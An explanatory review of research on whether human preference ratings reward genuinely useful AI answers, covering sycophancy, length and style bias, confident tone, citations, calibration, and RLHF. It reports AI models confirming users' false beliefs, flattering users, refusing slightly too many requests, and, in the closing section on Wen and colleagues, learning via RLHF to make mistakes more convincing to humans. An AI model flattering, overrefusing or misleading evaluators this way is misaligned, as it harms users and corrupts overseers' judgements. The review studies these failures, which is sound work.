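Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs up than average.

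Users gave substantially fewer thumbs up than average when there were signs that they had actually acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it instantly or that it hadn't sounded like them. But conversations in which there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs still got more thumbs up than average. Most of these users went on believing what Claude had confirmed, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

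A plausible explanation is that people learn from experience to correct their ratings only when they can see what went wrong. A woman who sends her sister a harsh message may get an angry reply within minutes, but one who has become convinced that her colleagues are spying on her can interpret almost anything they do as confirmation.

However, part of the drop in ratings comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on users' expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are less likely to give it a thumbs up. Users who sent Claude's message and were pleased with the result would not have counted as harmed. The researchers also compared different conversations, so they couldn't observe the same person changing her mind.

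The high ratings for risky conversations don't show that users misjudged them either. A shy person who asks Claude to write a difficult message may be glad she did, and her thumbs up would be correct. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgement isn't always harmful, and that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish for that kind of help. They also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

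The classifications are approximate. When the researchers compared Claude's severity ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, so a person might have rated a conversation mild when Claude rated it moderate.

In the December sample, the researchers found signs of a harmful or regretted action in 0.018% of conversations, and in 0.048% they found signs that someone had adopted a false belief. They consider these figures lower bounds. A person who regrets sending a message Claude wrote has little reason to return to the conversation, so a company that relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will rarely learn about it.

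## Are the mistakes random or steered by surface features?

People often fail to prefer the plans, explanations and advice that help them most, but developers rarely rely on one person's choice. Combining many people's votes removes most random mistakes, but when people share a mistake, it makes that mistake more certain to appear in the result.

Suppose each of n raters (an odd number) has the same chance p of picking the more useful of two answers, and they judge independently. Then

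P(majority is right) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. If p is 55%, a majority of 11 is right about 63% of the time and a majority of 101 about 84%. Now suppose the less useful answer looks more thorough, which lowers p to 45%. A majority of 101 is then right only about 16% of the time.

In real requests, the more useful answer will sometimes look better and sometimes look worse. Suppose it looks better in half of all pairs, and raters pick it 75% of the time in those pairs and 35% of the time in the rest. In this example, adding raters lowers accuracy. A single rater is right 55% of the time on average, but a majority vote of 101 raters is right only 50% of the time, because it is almost always right when the more useful answer looks better and almost always wrong when it looks worse.

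*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people strongly favoured whichever answer came last, whether they read or heard the answers. Experimenters can turn this shared bias into random error by shuffling the order so that each answer comes last equally often. They can't do the same with length or tone, because those are part of the answer.

### Length, formatting and style control

In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini did surprisingly well on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* analyzes its contests, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

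LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called *style control*. LMSYS, the group then running the Arena, added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: length, and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. If a and b are the two models' scores, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Each z measures how far answer A exceeds answer B on one feature, relative to their total:

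z = normalized value of (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each g is the weight voters seem to give a feature. The regression finds the model scores and weights that together make the recorded votes most probable.

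It can separate a model's strength from its length because the gap in length between any two models varies from request to request. If a model does better than usual when its answer is unusually long, the weight for length goes up. The leaderboard then ranks the models by a and b alone, as if all their answers had the same style.

In its regression, LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins 56% of the time. An answer that is one standard deviation higher in lists wins only 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

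If two models each win half of their contests but one writes answers that are a unit longer, that model's corrected score is 0.249 lower than its rival's, which means it would win about 44% of contests between equally long answers. Corrections like this moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and positive or negative sentiment to the features.

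Style control may remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style. LMSYS points out that an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better. The regression can't separate the effect of length on the vote from the effect of quality. Style control may also remove too little, because it adjusts only for the features included in the regression. LMSYS therefore wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Even a perfect correction would show only how people vote when answers look alike, not which answer helps them.

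Style can also help the reader. In Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, disabled participants compared GPT-4o's comments on prejudiced language with comments that other disabled people had written. They agreed equally with both but preferred the AI's comments, partly because they found the style more accessible. If the style made the comments easier to understand, preferring them was not a mistake.

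### Confident wording

To vary tone, Hosking and colleagues gave five 2023 language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses, another looked for specific kinds of error, and a third rated their assertiveness.

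Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone misled people, because good answers might also sound more confident, so the researchers checked 300 answers for errors themselves. The table leaves out answers where the model refused.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
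| Write cautiously | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer in the opposite order from the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hiring more crowdworkers of the same kind would have given a more precise version of the same wrong ranking.

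The researchers' sample included only about 60 answers in each of five styles. The difference between their error rates for cautious answers (12.5%) and assertive ones (24.6%) could be chance, so we can't be sure that assertive answers contained more errors. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% on the assertive answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own marks as an estimate rather than an unbiased standard.

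There were also good reasons to dislike the cautious versions. Models refused 24% of requests when told to sound uncertain, compared with 3.5% without that instruction. Someone who needed a recipe might reasonably prefer a confident answer with a mistake in it to no recipe. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Complex language didn't mislead people in the same way. People tended to rate complex answers as higher quality (a correlation of 0.53), and the researchers found slightly fewer factual errors in them (18.6%) than in simple answers (25.0%). If that difference is real, people who took technical vocabulary as a sign of knowledge were using a weak but valid clue.

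### Citations

A reader can use the citations in an AI answer to check it, but she may simply count them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from 13 models that could search the web. The same kind of regression as style control gave the number of citations a weight of 0.209, which means an answer with one unit more than an otherwise equal rival would win 55% of the time.

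A language model then classified each citation in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so visitors seem to have rewarded both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable effect.

Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence people, but they stress that their results are only correlations. A model that searches more widely may give both a better answer and more irrelevant citations. If the language model that labelled the citations mistook some supporting ones for irrelevant ones, the two weights would also look more alike than they are.

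The votes weren't random, either. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the visitors 68% of the time.

Researchers comparing scientific answers don't seem to favour an answer just for having more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection of votes by 102 researchers who could open the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer that spread its citations over more sources, instead of citing a few repeatedly, was 1.8 points more likely to win.

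Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from a second collection, ResearchQA. Answers in that collection also lost about 10 points when their in-text citations didn't match their reference list, so these raters evidently noticed more about the citations than their number.

Visitors to Search Arena could also follow links, and they differed from the scientists in expertise, in what they asked and probably in how much time they took. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people stop favoring answers with more citations once they can check them. To find out whether access to the sources matters, someone would have to give the same answers to similar people with and without it.

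### Flattery against substance

The best evidence that crowds mostly reward the right things comes from HUMAINE, Prolific's collection of votes. Its June 2026 analysis estimates how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it is one standard deviation ahead of its rival on a given property. An odds ratio of 1.28, for example, raises the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%.

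| Property of the answer | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for each model's general strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophantic | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Long | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

The chances in the last column are based on the odds ratios adjusted for model strength. On these figures, an answer one standard deviation worse at achieving the user's goal would have to be about two standard deviations more flattering to have an even chance of being chosen. Flattery had almost no correlation with goal achievement (0.04), so people weren't rewarding it as a sign of a good answer. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, also suggest that flattery itself attracts people.

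More than half of flattery's apparent advantage disappears after controlling for model strength. Prolific attributes this to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation is puzzling because weak models lose more often, which should reduce flattery's apparent advantage in the pooled votes. Ordinary politeness seems to matter less than flattery. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that polite phrases were almost equally common in the chosen and rejected answers it examined.

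In Prolific's data, there were 2.49 wins by more effective answers that were neither longer nor more flattering for every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60). The ratio leaves out wins by more effective answers that were also longer or more flattering, where we can't tell what earned the vote. It also leaves out wins by less effective answers that had neither advantage, which are mistakes too. So the ratio doesn't mean that people ranked answers correctly 71% of the time.

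Apart from Prolific's commercial interest in the result, the main weakness is that a language model judged which answers were effective. If the model's errors were only random, people's preference for substance would be stronger than the 1.28 suggests. But if the model and the crowd both rate answers higher for merely seeming complete, the 1.28 would overstate that preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested AI judges and found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures.

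Some of HUMAINE's own results fit badly with the idea that people usually prefer the answer with better substance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. People found them careful and clinical. The more appropriately hedged answer also did slightly worse than its rival (odds ratio 0.91), which is consistent with what Hosking and colleagues found about assertive tone in much older models.

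Votes for human writing follow a similar pattern. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Votes were associated mainly with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. But forum users may vote for an answer because it entertained them, so the pattern isn't necessarily a failure of judgement.

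Much of what people choose remains unexplained. Prolific tried to predict individual votes from everything it could measure about a conversation, and no method got more than about 66% right. In one attempt, a language model proposed explanations for people's choices, such as a preference for answers that commit to a recommendation. When the researchers scored these features with the winner hidden, including them made the predictions slightly worse, so plausible explanations for a choice can evidently be wrong.

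The remaining third could be random error, or people could be responding consistently to something that nobody has measured. Asking the same people to repeat the same comparisons would help separate these possibilities, but Prolific had not yet done so. Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge, so making the crowd more demographically varied is unlikely to cancel out its errors.

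Removing flattery, length and unjustified confidence from the scores hardly changed HUMAINE's ranking of models. The corrected and original rankings correlated at 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th place to 10th. The models that flatter most were already near the bottom, so surface features seldom determined which model ranked higher.

Surface features may decide more contests as models become more alike. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, and attributes this to a growing number of near-ties on substance. A small bias can decide a near-tie when many people vote. If 1,001 people compare two equally effective answers, and each has a 53% chance of picking the more flattering one, the majority will pick it about 97% of the time.

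### Why studies disagree about length

Chatbot Arena's voters seemed to like longer answers, while HUMAINE's slightly preferred shorter ones. The table shows how much one standard deviation of extra length changed an answer's chance of winning, with the other measured features held constant. This assumes that the weights from both Arena studies are per standard deviation.

| Votes | Source of the estimate | Change in the chance of winning |
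|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | LMSYS | +6 points |
| Search Arena, 2025, all requests | Miroyan and colleagues | +8 points |
| Search Arena, 2025, requests for a fact | Miroyan and colleagues | +4 points |
| ResearchQA | Hou and colleagues | +21 points |
| SciArena | Hou and colleagues | −1 point (could be chance) |
| HUMAINE, to June 2026 | Prolific | −1 point |

One possible explanation is that people like length only up to a point. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves. If so, the longer answer will tend to win in a collection of mostly short answers and lose in a collection of mostly long ones. HUMAINE's participants complained about "walls of text" but also praised thorough answers, sometimes from the same model. According to Prolific, long answers win when they are more complete and lose when they are padded.

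How length affects people's choices also depends on the purpose of the request and whether they read or hear the answer. Someone who asks for a date doesn't need three paragraphs, which fits the smaller effect of length for factual requests in Search Arena. Someone who has to carry out a plan herself has a good reason to want fewer steps. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that listeners were less sensitive to length than readers.

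The large effect of length in ResearchQA may come partly from the choice of models, because every pair compared GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If people preferred one of the two for other reasons and it also wrote longer answers, some of that preference would look like a preference for length. SciArena's comparisons covered 23 models, so Hou and colleagues could allow for differences between models, and they found no reliable preference for length there.

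These explanations are plausible, but most of the studies only observed the lengths that models produced. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied length deliberately. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents for 30 realistic tasks, with instructions to make the analysis excellent, good or intermediate. Practising lawyers compared the versions and picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The better versions were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and collected another 300 comparisons.

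They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers beat guessing by 17 percentage points, which leaves about 6 points for everything else, so with equally long documents the lawyers might have picked the intended version about 56% of the time. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it.

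Yang and colleagues don't conclude that the lawyers were biased, because a careful legal document may need more space to cover unusual cases. They didn't measure what the extra pages would have done for a client, so we can't tell whether those pages were worth reading. Balepur and colleagues did measure how much plans helped people in Planorama. People preferred shorter plans, and for trivia questions the shorter plans also helped more.

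## Do people know when they are judging badly?

A person who often picks the worse of two answers can limit the damage by asking for help or declining to choose when she is unsure. But experiments with AI have found that people are only slightly more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. People have also overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, their own scores when using AI, and how much time AI saved them. These experiments are only indirect evidence about preference judgements, because none of them asked people how sure they were that one output would help them more than another.

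A person's confidence is more useful when her discrimination is higher. Suppose she picks the more useful output 60% of the time, and a developer keeps only the half of her picks that she is surest about. If her discrimination is 0.5, which is chance, the kept picks are right 60% of the time. At 0.6 they are right about 67% of the time, and at 0.75 about 78%. These figures assume that her confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong picks. In the experiments below, people's discrimination was usually around 0.6.

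### Confidence in an AI model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that an AI model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on ten subjects. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper calls GPT-4o, answered 336 trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation. Most knew little about the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to rely on what the model wrote.

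The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, its confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other letters. For trivia, the researchers gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

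| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of people, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error of people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination of the model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination of people, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
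| Discrimination of people, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between people and models the *calibration gap* and the *discrimination gap*. With GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations, both gaps were 0.16. On the multiple-choice questions, people were miscalibrated mainly because they trusted the models too much.

The choice of questions probably exaggerated this overconfidence. The researchers selected questions so that the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones people saw. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have been well calibrated on the larger set but 22 points overconfident in the experiment.

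The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people did so poorly at telling them apart on the same questions. The models' explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. People who thought they knew a subject weren't clearly better at judging the answers. With GPT-3.5, their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for people who rated their knowledge lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

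All three models are now old. Newer models may make people look better calibrated just by being right more often, since high confidence is more often justified. People's calibration error was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers than for the other two models' answers, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini also answered different questions from the other two, so we can't attribute the smaller error to the model alone.

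### How wording and length change confidence

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations given to another 179 people. Each answer came with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model.

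People trusted an answer more when the model expressed more certainty. They also trusted the same answer more when its explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this ability, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. The data were about four times more likely if there was no difference between the two conditions than if there was one.

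Steyvers and colleagues infer that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. But reading more closely might not have helped much, because the model wrote each explanation after choosing an answer, so even wrong answers came with one-sided arguments in their favor.

Discrimination was so low in this experiment partly because the model's stated certainty was unrelated to its real confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ones when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones when it was above 75%. This narrowed both gaps for all three models, as the table shows.

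The researchers chose these cut-offs because they worked well on the same responses, so the improvement would be somewhat smaller with new people. However, averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.20 and discrimination was 0.65, both better than with ordinary explanations. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain.

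Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. When the researchers told it to be unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version ended by naming another answer as correct. Some people may therefore have become less confident because the reasons were bad, rather than because the model expressed doubt.

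Matched wording helped people recognize which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it didn't improve their own answers to the multiple-choice questions because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones. Outside the experiment they could have looked the answers up, so knowing when to doubt the model would have been more useful.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. People then wrote out step by step how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

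Trying to explain how something works lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it tests what they know. Someone who has used a zip thousands of times knows what it does and can picture the slider and the teeth. She may mistake this for knowing how the slider makes the teeth lock together, until she tries to explain that step and can't. People rarely have to explain such mechanisms, so they rarely discover what they don't know. It is also unclear where a full explanation of a device should end, so knowing part of it can feel like knowing all of it.

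Ratings fell much more for devices than for facts, procedures or film plots. This suggests that people weren't just overconfident about everything, or more modest after any difficult task.

Students don't get this test when they read an AI explanation, because the model has already written the missing step. This might help explain why learners often fail to prefer the explanations that teach them more. But Rozenblit and Keil didn't study AI explanations, and their result is about how accurately people judge their own understanding. If trying to explain the material lowered a student's opinion of two AI explanations equally, she would be less overconfident but would still prefer the same one. For her to switch to the more useful explanation, her opinion of the other would have to fall more.

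People can also fail to notice that an AI system has become harder to understand. When Schuff and colleagues made a system that classified texts behave more randomly, people became worse at predicting its answers, but they didn't feel that it was less predictable. Explanations can, however, help people judge whether a system's output is correct, as they did in a study of stock-price predictions that Schuff and colleagues cite.

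### Estimating one's own score

People who solve problems with AI also have to judge how well they and the AI have done together. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 246 people answered 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They had to send at least one message about each problem to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

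The researchers compared the scores of people who used AI with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without it in an earlier study. In a second experiment, they recruited new groups to work with and without AI and offered a small bonus for accurate estimates.

| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
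| With AI, first experiment (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 82 | 77 | 0.62 |
| With AI, second experiment (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 86 | 83 | 0.62 |
| Without AI, second experiment (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 78 | 73 | 0.61 |

People with AI solved more problems than people without it, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost four points. Confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in both groups. The second experiment therefore gives little reason to think that AI made people better or worse at judging their own performance.

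Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the first experiment and found a stronger bias towards overestimation with AI. But that comparison used the earlier study's participants, who had worked under somewhat different conditions. In the second experiment, the model showed no clear difference between the two groups.

AI did seem to change who misjudged their own performance most. Without AI, less skilled people tend to overestimate themselves more than skilled people do, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this effect no longer appeared in their model for people using AI. One reason may be that GPT-4o brought most people to a similar score of around 14, so their self-assessments had smaller differences in performance to reflect.

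Doing the problems didn't correct people's overestimates of their scores. Before the first experiment, participants expected to solve 16.0 problems with AI. Afterwards, without having been told which answers were right, they gave a slightly higher estimate. They actually averaged slightly less than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 13.7. In response to an open question about how they used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

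People who said they had more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments). They rated their own understanding, though, so this may only mean that people who overestimate their scores also overestimate how well they understand AI.

Participants estimated the benefit of AI more accurately than their own scores. After the first experiment, they thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, 4.9 fewer than they thought they had solved with it. The comparison with the earlier study suggests that the real gain was about 3.5. Participants had overestimated their scores both with and without AI, and much of the error cancelled out in the difference. People can therefore badly misjudge the quality of their work and still be roughly right about whether a tool improved it.

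Overconfidence can also stop people from accepting help. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance relied less on an AI system's advice. They also did worse than others on most measures, although this is partly because people with low scores have more room to overestimate themselves.

### Developers' estimates of the time AI saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the 16 developers mentioned earlier thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The researchers work at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Their trial tests whether people can judge the benefit of a tool, which is different from choosing the more useful of two outputs.

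The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. They listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. The researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When they allowed it, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

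| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecasts by economists | 39% less |
| Forecasts by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecasts by the developers | 24% less |
| The developers' estimates afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it would take 80. The confidence interval for the measured effect is 2% to 39% more time, so the gap between the developers' estimate and the measured time is unlikely to be due to chance.

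The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but not whether AI would shorten them. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the time they actually spent on tasks with AI, and 0.59 on tasks without it.

Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they could use AI. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the model and reviewed its output. Some said using AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against this explanation.

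Developers could choose to work without AI even on tasks where the researchers allowed it. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, they could have avoided most of the lost time. A few said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the others.

The trial was small, and the developers reported their own working times. They also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from AI than most programmers would. The researchers warn against concluding that AI slows down developers in general. The developers' misperception could also differ where AI clearly saves a lot of time.

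The tools have improved since then. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New participants took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though the lower pay may also have been a reason, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore probably missed some of the largest time savings, and METR thinks the true speedup was greater than it estimated.

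The follow-up doesn't compare perceived and measured speed, so we can't tell whether the developers had become better judges. If the original group still believed that AI cut their time by 20%, they could now be about right simply because the tools had improved.

Speed is also only one kind of benefit. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value AI allowed them to create. This can differ from time saved because AI may change which tasks people take on. A developer who finds AI valuable might be right even if it doesn't speed up her existing tasks. However, the survey relied on people's own estimates.

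People may also misjudge their use of AI on simple tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks on average, but those who had the choice used it for 47%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort.

### Confidence in a choice between two outputs

To measure how well calibrated people's preference judgements are, researchers would have to ask how sure people are of each choice, then find out which output helped more. None of the studies in this section did this. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence that a single answer was correct, Fernandes and colleagues measured confidence in people's own answers, and Becker and colleagues compared estimates of a tool's overall effect with its measured effect. In Planorama, people could express doubt about a pair of plans only by declaring a tie.

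These kinds of confidence may differ a lot. Both basketball plans were correct, and someone could have been rightly certain of that without knowing which would help her more. But comparing two outputs may reveal a difference that is hard to see in either one alone. A person who can't say whether an answer has a 60% or an 80% chance of being right may still notice that the other answer contradicts itself. So we can't assume that people's discrimination would also be around 0.6 for preferences.

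The ratings in the SMART vocabulary study are closer to the evidence needed, because each student rated a mnemonic and then tried to learn the word with it. The ratings had almost no correlation with learning, which suggests, but does not prove, that students were poor at telling helpful mnemonics from unhelpful ones.

Adding a question about confidence to Planorama might not have shown whether people know when they are judging badly, because the study often misidentified the more helpful plan. Suppose people are right in 70% of the pairs they feel surer about and 50% of the rest. If only 70% of the study's labels for the better plan are correct, people's measured accuracy would be 58% and 50%, so the 20-point difference would shrink to 8 points. An experiment with one choice per pair would need about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If enough people used each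 plan to make 90% of the labels correct, the experiment would need only about 300 pairs, which is how many Planorama had.

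## What does training on these judgements do to a model?

In the experiments so far, people judged outputs that already existed. When a developer trains a model on such judgements, people's mistakes affect what the model writes for all its users. Training on biased judgements can still make a model more useful, but it can also leave the model no better or make it worse, and people may like the new version more in all three cases.

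### Selecting on a flawed score

The simplest way to use a score is to have a model write several outputs and keep the one that scores highest. RLHF changes the model instead of choosing among its outputs, but it also favours whatever scores well, so the simpler method shows what can go wrong with RLHF too.

Take an invented example in which raters give surface appeal twice as much weight as benefit:

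judged quality = benefit + 2 × surface appeal

Benefit and surface appeal each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model writes 16 outputs, and the developer keeps the one with the highest judged quality. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but only part of that gain is a gain in benefit:

average gain in benefit = 1.77 × (1 + 2c) / √(5 + 4c)

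Here c is the correlation between benefit and surface appeal. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, along with the raters' ranking accuracy on random pairs of outputs.

| Correlation between benefit and surface appeal | Ranking accuracy | Gain in judged quality | Gain in surface appeal | Gain in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 50% | 1.77 | 1.53 | 0 |
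| −0.8 | 35% | 1.77 | 1.58 | −0.79 |

If the two properties are unrelated, the developer gets a more useful output despite the bias, though a perfect judge would have gained 1.77. A negative correlation can arise when people like something that makes an output less useful, such as an explanation that gives away the answer. At a correlation of −0.5, selection doesn't give users a more useful output, and at −0.8 a random pick would have been better.

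Judged quality rises by the same amount in all three cases, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell them apart. Selecting from more outputs moves benefit further in the same direction. With the best of 1,000 outputs, the gain or loss of 0.79 grows to 1.45.

Rankings only slightly more accurate than chance are therefore enough to improve plans somewhat. In this example, raters who are right 60% of the time, which is consistent with the Planorama results, would raise benefit by 0.55 standard deviations. Scores that are barely more accurate than guessing, like those of the reward models in Planorama, would improve plans much less.

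A model can also become more useful and more flattering at the same time. In Prolific's votes, flattery had a little under half the weight of achieving the user's goal, and the two were almost uncorrelated. If nothing else had influenced those votes, keeping the best of 16 answers would raise goal achievement by about 1.6 standard deviations and flattery by about 0.8.

Real training is less predictable because the correlation can change as the model's outputs become less like those people originally judged. For example, some extra detail may make an answer more useful, while a lot more only pads it. But training on judgements can work very well when people see the result they are judging. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots learned nearly as much from people's comparisons as from the true score.

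### Training that made mistakes harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. It used tasks with known answers to measure how often a model was right separately from how often people believed it.

In the reading task, a model received a passage, a question about it and two possible answers. It chose one answer and argued for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

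The researchers used two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, and first trained them on examples. For the reading task, they then tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

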